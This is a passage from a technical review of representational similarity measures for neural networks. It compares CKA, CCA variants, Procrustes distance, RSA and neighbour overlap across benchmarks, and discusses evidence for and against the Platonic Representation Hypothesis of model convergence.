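They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared all the layers except the output layer. Guessing among the remaining nine would succeed about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on ten small translation transformers, whose encoders have 12 sublayers (attention and MLP in turn), so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of layers matched correctly using each score. The transformer results are for activations taken after each sublayer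 adds its output to the residual stream.

| Score | Image classifiers | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear predictivity | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1 | 98.1 |

CKA is nearly perfect on image classifiers, but on transformers mean CCA beats linear CKA by 17 points. Layer width probably explains much of the reversal. The image classifier's layers differ greatly in width, and mean CCA tends to rise with width, so a wide layer can be wrongly matched with layers at any depth. That would also explain why mean CCA did worse than guessing there. The transformer layers all have the same width, and the 75,804 tokens in the test far outnumber the neurons.

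The ranking also depends on where in the network activations are recorded. Just before the attention or MLP step, linear CKA matched 95.6% of the sublayers and mean CCA matched 85.3%. Linear CKA's weaker result in the residual stream may come from large directions that persist from one sublayer to the next and make neighbouring layers hard to tell apart, though Kornblith and colleagues didn't test this. The RBF kernel gives less weight to large distances, so its 98.1% is consistent with that explanation, but halving the bandwidth lowers the figure to 76.2%.

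The test assumes that layers at the same position do the same job, which isn't always true. Kornblith and colleagues also trained an image classifier with each layer repeated eight times. More than half of its layers had representations very similar to the last one, and probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. In such a network, a good similarity measure might fail to pick out the matching layer because many layers are nearly interchangeable. The test also depends only on which layer scores highest. CKA can pick the right layer whether the two copies score 0.9 or 0.3, so success doesn't show how similar networks from different seeds are.

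### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues wanted scores to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity). They first checked each property informally.

To test specificity, they compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of another trained from a different seed, averaging over five pairs of models. According to PWCCA, layer 7 was farther from layer 7 of the other model than from any layer of its own, so changing the seed made more difference than moving from the middle of the network to either end. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance placed it closer to its counterpart only when the layers of its own model were four or five layers away. To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components, as described earlier. The sentiment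 probe's accuracy had fallen to 63% by the time CKA detected the change, compared with 70% for Procrustes distance and 75% for PWCCA.

Ding and colleagues then turned both checks into a single number:

1. Collect representations that differ in known ways, such as seed and layer.
2. Measure one ability for each of them, such as the accuracy of a probe.
3. Take the most accurate representation as the reference, and compute its distance to every other.
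4. Compute the rank correlation between these distances and the gaps in accuracy.

The reference has to be a good model, because two bad models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes and be far apart. The table shows the rank correlations for language models.

| What differs between the representations | Ability | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
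| Seed and layer | probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

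Procrustes distance has the highest average, 0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. It comes first in only one row but is never last. Its lead is small, and on image networks it is practically tied with CKA, at 0.303 against 0.307. Hayne and colleagues later extended the approach to larger image networks. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues reports that Procrustes distance and CKA tracked changes in function better than CCA-based scores did in a test that deleted neurons from such networks.

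The fourth row undermines the informal specificity check. It covers 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary sentence pairs but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores on ordinary sentences only, yet the scores partly predicted these differences. PWCCA, which had failed the specificity check, predicted them best. Part of what had looked like oversensitivity to the seed was therefore a response to a real difference in behaviour.

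No score was much use in the last two rows. Ding and colleagues give two possible reasons. The models in these rows varied less in accuracy, which leaves less to detect, and they differed in two seeds at once. The paper presents these rows as a challenge for future scores.

### Six tests, 24 measures and no overall winner

The benchmark ReSi, by Klabunde and colleagues, evaluates 24 similarity measures with six tests. It covers 14 network designs and seven data sets of images, language, and graphs such as citation networks. Two of the tests use models that differ only in their training seed and correlate the similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions.

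In three tests, models should be more similar within a group than between groups. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue in the training data indicated the correct answer, or how heavily the training data had been altered to make the models robust. The last test compares layers within one network and requires similarity to fall as layers get farther apart.

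The results for BERT on a set of film-review sentences show how much the tests disagree. The three rows about groups give the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every pair within a group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The other rows give rank correlations.

| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Shared neighbours (Jaccard) | Best of the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
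| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Artificial clues | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The Jaccard measure is similar to neighbour overlap, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs on at least one of the two lists. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but ranks near the bottom in most other rows. Its success with layers also depends on the network, as its correlation for the image classifier ResNet18 was only 0.11.

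CKA isn't the best measure in any row here, but it ranks first for language across all models and data sets because it is rarely far behind the best. It ranks eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard measure is the best overall for images, and neighbour-based measures also do well on graphs. Klabunde and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a measure to suit the task, and using CKA or distance correlation (a related measure computed from distances) as the default for language models.

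Preprocessing alone can make a large difference to a measure's score. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance, one of which first divides each activation matrix by its norm. In the random-label test on BERT, the version that divides by the norm scored 0.49 and the other scored 0.86. Memorising random labels apparently changed the overall size of the activations, and dividing by the norm removes that difference.

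The advice about language models needs some caution because the benchmark covers only BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned as classifiers, and uses only their last hidden layer except in the test of layer order. Researchers also can't fully control what a network learns. Two models trained with different artificial clues might both ignore the clues, and a high similarity score would then be correct but count as an error in the benchmark. Klabunde and colleagues checked the models' accuracy to guard against this, but accuracy doesn't fully show how a model reaches its answers.

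### Families or behaviour

Two research groups with two members in common tested similarity scores on image models and ranked them differently. The test by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, covered six families of models, such as convolutional networks and transformers trained with or without labels. RSA separated the families best. On the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and 0 for models on the boundary between them, RSA reached 0.56, soft matching 0.29, Procrustes 0.21 and linear predictivity 0.13. Two other measures of separation ranked the four similarity scores in the same order.

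In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) judged similarity measures by how well they matched similarities in the models' behaviour. They used 19 image models, some untrained, and 20 data sets, including silhouettes, faces and flowers. For each data set, they trained a linear classifier on every model's activations and measured how far the classifiers agreed, for example on which images they got right and which classes they confused. They then correlated these behavioural similarities between models with the representational similarities given by each measure. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA.

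RSA is better than Procrustes at recognising families but worse at tracking behaviour. The two papers use different versions of RSA, which may explain some of the difference. Soft matching ranks second at separating families in Wu and colleagues' test and first in Bo and colleagues' own data, but it isn't among the three scores that stand out for tracking behaviour.

Bo and colleagues' data suggest why. All their behavioural measures separated trained from untrained models, with a gap of at least 1.68 times the typical spread, but the gap between convolutional networks and transformers was at most 0.61 times the spread. The two designs behave much alike once trained, so a score that separates them sharply reflects something that hardly affects behaviour, which may be useful or a fault depending on the purpose of the comparison.

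The behavioural ranking has a weakness. In the same data, Procrustes, CKA and RSA also best separated trained from untrained models, and any score that does this will correlate with behaviour in a set that contains both. The ranking might differ among trained models alone. When Ding and colleagues and ReSi compared trained models that differed only in their seeds, correlations with accuracy were often weak. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions and that their linear classifiers assume one way of reading out behaviour.

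The criterion used to choose a score also limits what the score can later show. If a researcher picks RSA because it separates model families, that choice favours finding differences between families, which is a problem if the next question is whether those families are converging. Likewise, a score chosen because it agrees with behaviour can't then provide independent evidence that models with similar representations behave alike. These tests also can't establish a best score overall, however many are run, because each one can only show how well a score matches the idea of similarity that the test's designers started with.

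### Outlying inputs and large directions

Another kind of test tries to make a score misleading. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) altered representations in ways that changed CKA but barely changed the network's function. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, they could even make the CKA scores between several layers match values chosen in advance. They also proved how CKA responds to a large class of simple changes, which explains its sensitivity to outliers and to changes that leave classes just as easy to separate with a straight boundary.

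The four-input example shows the effect of a single outlier. If input 1 in model A moves from (2, 1) to (20, 10) and the other inputs stay the same, input 1 is still on the positive side of both neurons, so a later layer that depends only on the signs gives the same output as before. The output is also unchanged if input 1 in model B moves from (1, 2) to (10, 20).

| Comparison | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Neighbour overlap, k = 1 |
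|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, nothing moved | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A with a copy of A in which input 1 has moved | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| A with B, input 1 moved in both | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Moving one input makes A look about as different from its own copy as from B. A and B look almost identical when the same input is an outlier in both, even though the other three inputs haven't changed. Procrustes similarity doesn't protect against a shared outlier this extreme. Neighbour overlap ignores how far away the outlier is, but it still changes because the outlier is no longer the nearest neighbour of any other input.

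CKA is defensible as a measure of geometry, since the arrangement of the inputs did change. But that defence doesn't justify concluding that two networks work differently because their score is low, or alike because it is high.

A few very large directions, such as the extreme coordinates of the residual stream, can have a similar effect. Suppose two models each have 1,000 ordinary directions with a variance of 1, which have nothing to do with each other, and one shared direction in which activations are ten times as large, so that its variance is 100. With unlimited inputs, the scores are

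$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1000} \approx 0.91, \qquad s_{\text{Procrustes}} = \frac{100}{100 + 1000} \approx 0.09, \qquad \bar\rho_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{1001} \approx 0.001$$

The models share only one direction out of 1,001, yet CKA is 0.91. Calibration by shuffling wouldn't lower this score much, because that one direction really is shared. Deleting the largest component from both models and recomputing CKA would reveal the problem, because the score would fall to about zero.

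Ding and colleagues' deletion test is evidence that something like this happens in a trained language model, since CKA did not detect the deletions until only about 23 of BERT's 768 directions were left. They suggest that the dominance of the largest directions may also explain why CKA was worse than Procrustes distance at predicting accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs. However, BERT is small and old. The size of the effect in a current model depends on how extreme its largest directions are and whether they vary between inputs, because centring the data removes a constant coordinate, however large it is.

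### Reorganised neurons

A network can also change while the scores stay the same. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. For half of the networks, they added a term to the training loss that made neurons respond more alike if they responded most strongly to the same digit. Neurons in an ordinary network respond in varying degrees to several digits, but with the extra term each neuron came to specialise in one. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

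Bertram and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind and compared both with the ordinary ones:

| Similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Arrangement of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The last row shows results for a measure that Bertram and colleagues propose. It treats each neuron as a point whose position depends on its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of points. The drop to 0.502 confirms that the extra training term worked as Bertram and colleagues intended. The drop is weaker evidence that the measure would find important differences elsewhere, because they chose a manipulation that the measure was suited to detect.

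The networks also differed in ways that don't depend on the new measure. In the specialised networks, neurons with the same favourite digit were more strongly connected, and the parts of the network that contributed to different digits overlapped less. The specialised networks classified 28.2% of heavily blurred digits correctly, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks. That difference is significant but small, and hardly supports the paper's claim that the two kinds of network have fundamentally different internal architectures.

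RSA, CKA and Procrustes would probably miss much of this, because all three ignore rotations, and a rotation can turn neurons that respond to particular digits into neurons that each respond to a mixture of digits. As with neuron matching, how much this matters depends on whether the axes are meaningful at that layer.

Bertram and colleagues found similar gaps in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. RSA and CKA scores between the full population and a random 5% of its neurons were close to their maximum. The scores also stayed high when the team picked neurons from a few tight functional groups instead of from the whole range, but the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier dropped, from 0.80 to 0.20 in one set of visual cortex recordings. The tightly grouped neurons kept the overall pattern of distances between stimuli but lost much of the fine detail needed to tell the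 stimuli apart.

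## Surveys of trained models and the question of convergence

Nobody knows in advance how similar two large trained models should be, so surveys compare many models and look for a pattern. Most of the recent surveys examine whether models become more alike as they become more capable.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this idea. It proposes that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and larger models trained on more varied tasks would recover more of the reality behind them.

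They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best one, and training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger models. They also derive a version of the claim for an idealised world of discrete events, where every image or text records one event without loss. A contrastive model learns to distinguish observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of its representations of $a$ and $b$ equals, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

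$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other. Lossless records have the same probabilities as the events behind them, so a model of images and a model of texts end up with the same table of dot products. Centring removes the constant, so linear CKA between the two models would be 1. Real captions leave out much of an image, and Huh and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't strictly cover them. They suggest that the information the two kinds of data share may cap how far the models can agree.

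Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, measured with ten neighbours. Among 78 vision models compared on photographs of places, those that did well on a range of visual tasks overlapped more with one another than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues then gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The overlap between the two kinds of model rose roughly in a straight line with how well the language model predicted web text. It reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 out of ten expected by chance. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the representations.

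### What remains after calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using scores calibrated by shuffling the inputs. They used the same 1,024 captioned images to compare 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs). They measured how each score correlated with the ranking of the language models by capability.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
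|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić conclude that the apparent convergence in overall geometry came largely from the width and depth of the models. Comparisons between video and language models gave a similar pattern. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on small distances, showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to place the same inputs near each other but not at the same distances. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships".

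This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse. The argument from pointwise mutual information predicts agreement on the whole table of similarities, so it doesn't explain why only neighbourhoods would converge, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić call the key open question.

The drop from 0.86 to 0.45 doesn't establish that overall geometry has stopped converging. With 12 language models, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, which is compatible with either no trend or a strong one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić claim only that they found little evidence of a trend.

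### Neighbours or distances

To separate the effect of scale from the effect of distances, You and colleagues used a two-by-two design with the skeleton overlap and distance weights described earlier:

| | Nearby inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs are related | neighbour overlap | skeleton overlap |
| Which are related, and how far apart they are | neighbour overlap with distance weights | skeleton overlap with distance weights |

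After calibration, both scores in the first row were above chance for each of the same 204 pairs, and both generally rose with model size. Adding the distance weights lowered both by nearly the same proportion. At $\tau = 1$, where the weights are lenient, neighbour overlap kept 85.6% of its value and skeleton overlap kept 83.0%. At $\tau = 0.1$ they kept 39.2% and 34.9%, and at $\tau = 0.01$ only 5.8% and 5.5%. The rise with model size also weakened as $\tau$ shrank. You and colleagues conclude that the main divide is between relations and distances, and that the one between local and global matters much less. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models, and with an alternative definition of distance that follows the local shape of the data.

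How badly the distances disagree is easier to judge from a simple model of the mismatches. If the differences in log distance follow a Laplace distribution (a symmetric peak with exponential tails) with average size $b$, the average weight is

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau+b}$$

With $b = 0.16$, this gives 86%, 38% and 6% at the three settings, very close to the results for neighbours. A typical shared neighbour is therefore about 17% farther away in one model than in the other, once both models' distances are put on the same overall scale. That difference is not large, but some of the closeness may be automatic because distances in wide models often fall in a narrow range.

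The strictest settings are also hard to interpret. An overlap of 0.15 on 1,024 inputs amounts to about 1,500 shared neighbours. At $\tau = 0.0001$, the formula gives them an average weight of 0.0006, so together they count for about as much as one exact match. Noise alone could make a trend disappear at this setting. The skeleton has only 1,023 links, a tenth of the entries in the neighbour lists, which may be why its overlap fell to chance level sooner. At this setting, 40.2% of pairs still had significant skeleton overlap, and 89.7% still had significant neighbour overlap.

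The evidence for global convergence also has a weakness. Most of the skeleton's links join nearest neighbours, so it is a poor test of whether models agree about distant inputs. You et al. acknowledge that it captures only one form of global structure.

### How near a neighbour has to be

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues question whether the similarity found by comparing nearest neighbours is really local. They point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are enough to show that networks place a car near other cars, but not that they distinguish models of car. They compared the nearest neighbours of DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the original 1,024 Wikipedia images, then added millions of other images as possible neighbours. With 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one. The overlap stayed stable when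 they increased the number of neighbours to keep it at 1% of the set.

Likewise, with a million images, the trend with capability disappeared at $k = 10$ and returned when $k$ was 1% of the set. On this reading, the agreement that remains after calibration is about broad categories.

*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because adding inputs at a fixed $k$ shrinks the radius of every neighbourhood. That is true, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same increase in inputs. Smaller neighbourhoods alone therefore can't explain the near-total loss of agreement between images and text.

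Missing detail in the captions could account for more of it. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into classes, with generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. RSA between language and vision models then reached only 51–58% of the level between two vision models, while CKA reached 83–92%. CKA comes closer to that level because a few large directions dominate it. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest directions of each model, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest.

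They conclude that image and text models share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this poorly, because within single ImageNet classes, RSA scores between language and vision models were 77–85% of those between vision models, a smaller gap than across the whole set.

### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average overlap did, and overlap seemed to have levelled off. On two measures closer to next-word prediction, the old trend partly continued.

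*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer trend with better captions. The study compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and correlated their neighbour overlap with the language models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set with long, careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. On DOCCI, overlap also correlated with accuracy on a science test, but not with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

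The two results can both be right. Koepke and colleagues asked whether the newest models continue the earlier trend, whereas Herbst and colleagues measured a correlation across models ranging from the early BLOOMZ models to recent ones. A trend that rises and then flattens still gives a positive correlation across the full range. Repeating the test on the best captions with only the newest models would show whether the trend has flattened or is still rising.

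Herbst and colleagues also help answer the question Huh and colleagues left open about the score of 0.16. On the Wikipedia captions, DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reached 0.143 at their best pair of layers, while pairs of models of the same modality reached about 0.5. On DOCCI and another set with good captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models exceeded 0.3. They scored higher than CLIP, even though CLIP's developers trained its image and text halves to match. The original score was therefore low partly because of the captions, but agreement across modalities is still well below agreement within one. About 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions were enough to preserve most of the cross-modal agreement.

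### Level and trend among language models

Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models, from encoders such as BERT to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They used neighbourhood-weighted RSA, which measures agreement for nearby and distant sentences on the same scale. On sentences from the web, agreement was near 0.10 when the neighbourhoods covered 0.5% of the sentences, 0.31 when they covered 20%, and about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences.

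Wu and Khosla found that agreement is weakest in small neighbourhoods. This result and that of Gröger, Wen and Brbić can both hold, because Wu and Khosla measured the level of agreement, while Gröger, Wen and Brbić measured its trend with capability. For example, if agreement in small neighbourhoods rose from 0.05 to 0.15 as models improved, while agreement over all pairs stayed at 0.53, overall agreement would be higher throughout, but only local agreement would show convergence. Wu and Khosla also distinguish level from trend. The surveys also cover different kinds of models, as one compares language models with each other and the other compares them with vision models.

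Weak agreement between models in small neighbourhoods doesn't imply that they disagree whenever sentences are related, because sentences that are close in a model's representation aren't necessarily similar in meaning or grammar. Wu and Khosla built groups of 50 sentences that share one property and measured ordinary RSA within each group. RSA was 0.48 across unrelated sentences, 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning, and 0.44 among sentences that differ only in the people or things they name. It was much lower, at 0.33, only among sentences with the same syntactic form.

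### Which properties the agreement depends on

Two models could have similar representations because both respond to the meaning of sentences or because both respond to the words in them. Wu and Khosla's counterfactual RSA tests which explanation holds by altering the sentences that one model receives, for example by removing a negation.

1. Compute the distances between the original sentences in model A, $D^A_{ij} = d(f_A(x_i), f_A(x_j))$.
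2. In model B, compute the distance from every original sentence to every altered one, $D^{B,g}_{ij} = d(f_B(x_i), f_B(g(x_j)))$.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances, leaving out each sentence's distance to its own altered version.

If the alteration doesn't change B's representations, the result equals ordinary RSA. The drop from ordinary RSA measures how much the alteration disrupts the agreement.

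Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference to RSA, and neither did reversing the order of two sentences or rearranging an embedded clause. But changing the logical scope, such as from "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", reduced RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Wu and Khosla take this as a sign that the shared geometry reflects logical meaning as well as words.

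Part of the contrast has a simpler explanation. Wu and Khosla averaged the activations over all tokens, which tends to hide word order, and the swap of roles keeps the same words while the change of scope replaces one. They answer that the effect of scope is smallest in the first layer, where representations depend most on individual words, and grows towards the middle of the network. Averaging also doesn't hide all effects of word order, since scrambling the words in one model's input reduced RSA from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing reduced it only to 0.44. Still, model A never receives the altered sentences in this test, so a large drop shows that model B is sensitive to negation, but not that the two models represent it alike.

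Some of the agreement doesn't depend on meaning. When both models received the same lists of invented words, the RSA score was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words and about 0.48 for sentences with a single invented word. The models may be responding to features such as length and spelling. A score on natural sentences probably includes some of this agreement, so at most part of the score is evidence for a shared model of reality.

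### Choosing the inputs to get a different answer

A challenge at the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment showed how much the choice of inputs matters. In one track, participants had to find the 20 vision models with the most similar representations, and in the other, they had to find 1,000 images on which models differ most (*The Re-Align Hackathon*, 2026). The organisers scored both tracks with CKA.

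The winner of the second track used only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, the report on that entry, gives the reason. Write the activation matrix as $X = M + W$, where each row of $M$ is the average for the input's class and $W$ holds the deviations from it. The centred table of dot products is then

$$H(MM^\top + MW^\top + WM^\top + WW^\top)H$$

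The first term dominates when the classes are well separated, such as dogs, cars and furniture. If every image belongs to one class, all the rows of $M$ are identical, so centring removes them and leaves only $HWW^\top H$.

Suppose two models represent classes identically, along 20 directions with a variance of 10 each, while their representations of differences within classes are uncorrelated and occupy 500 directions with a variance of 1 each. Classes account for only 29% of the variance, but with unlimited inputs CKA is $2{,}000/(2{,}000+500) = 0.8$ across all classes and 0 within a single class.

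The winning entry started with 6,250 ImageNet pictures of 118 dog breeds and seven wild canids. A search then picked the 1,000 that gave the lowest average CKA among 25 stand-in models. On the challenge's full set of about 141 models, average CKA was 0.446, compared with 0.607 for the 72nd-place entry, which used other images. The winning result overstates the effect of using dogs, because the search selected pictures for low CKA. A random sample of dogs would probably have scored higher. In the other track, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* reports an average CKA of 0.729 on held-out images for 20 models with closely related designs.

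*Dogs aren't Cars*, which covers winning entries in both tracks, also reports that the most similar models under CKA were those with the lowest capacity. It suggests that small models can represent only the categories that every competent classifier must learn. This finding conflicts with Huh and colleagues' claim that larger models converge, though they used a different score and different images. Small models tend to be narrow, but width is unlikely to explain their similarity because CKA's chance level is lower for narrow models.

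### Models trained on separate languages

Shared training data could explain much of the similarity between language models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by comparing models each trained on a single language. Most of their comparisons used the Goldfish models, which share a design but not vocabularies, weights or training texts. They found at most 0.1% English in the training texts of the other languages they analysed.

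One study gave language models translations of the same sentences and computed linear CKA at the last layer for all 36 pairs of nine languages. The average was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled so that translations no longer matched. CKA was higher for languages with similar syntax, such as English and German (0.82), than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). Five models of roughly a billion parameters from different research groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

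CKA also rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes share the same 125-million-parameter design, so width and depth cannot explain the rise from 100 to 1,000 megabytes, although the chance level can shift for other reasons. Overall geometry may therefore converge between language models even if the evidence for convergence between language and vision models is weak.

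The scores may partly reflect surface features, since translations often have similar lengths and contain the same names and numbers. A stricter test suggests that the representations have more in common than this. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation from one Goldfish model's representations to another's on about 4,000 translated sentences, then applied it to new ones. The nearest representation in the second model was that of the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. With an unrestricted linear map, the average error was lower, but the nearest representation was correct only 81.4% of the time.

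The same rotation also transferred facts between models. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activations for the name of a country, rotated them and inserted them into the German model while it was completing a sentence about the capital of a different country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the activations came from the German model and about 50% for random activations. For the other four target languages, the rotation succeeded in between 66% and 85% of cases. These percentages count any rise in probability, even if the model's first choice stays the same, although the paper describes the result as flipping the prediction. They are also probably somewhat high, because Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer separately for each language to give a good result.

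## Matching layers between language models

Comparing two deep models usually means choosing a layer in each, such as the last one, or searching for the pair that scores highest. A layer-by-layer matrix keeps the scores of all the pairs, with a row for each layer of one model and a column for each layer of the other. For a three-layer model A and a six-layer model B, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

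| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Researchers usually draw the matrix as a heat map in which high scores are bright. Here the bright cells form a diagonal from one corner to the opposite one, which means that layers agree best at the same relative depth. Layer $i$ of a model with $L_A$ layers therefore matches layer $i L_B/L_A$ of a model with $L_B$ layers. If every pair of layers agreed equally well, the matrix would be uniformly bright.

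A layer's relative depth depends on what counts as a layer. Some researchers include the embedding and others don't. Wu and Khosla count blocks, and point out that the last block's output differs by a normalisation step from the final hidden state used in other analyses.

### A diagonal in every pair of 24 models

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) computed these matrices for 24 open-weight language models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took the activations of the last token in each of 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles, and scored similarity by neighbour overlap with $k = 10$.

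Wolfram and Schein begin with a single text, a page about training for ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share 7 of its 10 nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The shared neighbours include a quiz about a baking programme and a report on a Swedish prosecutor. Many of these texts end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter, though they otherwise seem to have nothing in common. At layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours are different from those at layer 10. Six of the new ten are also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma. Wolfram and Schein found no superficial feature that connects them, though they say one may exist.

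Wolfram and Schein argue that the main observation would need explaining even if the Twitter links made the agreement trivial, because two independently trained models would still have to group texts by the same trivial feature at one depth and by something else at another.

In all 276 pairs of models, average similarity was higher near the diagonal than away from it. Changing $k$ shifted the scores, but the diagonal pattern remained even at $k = 1$. Middle layers matched layers in other models about as well as early and late layers did, whereas John Wu, Belinkov and colleagues had reported in 2020 that early layers were the most alike across models.

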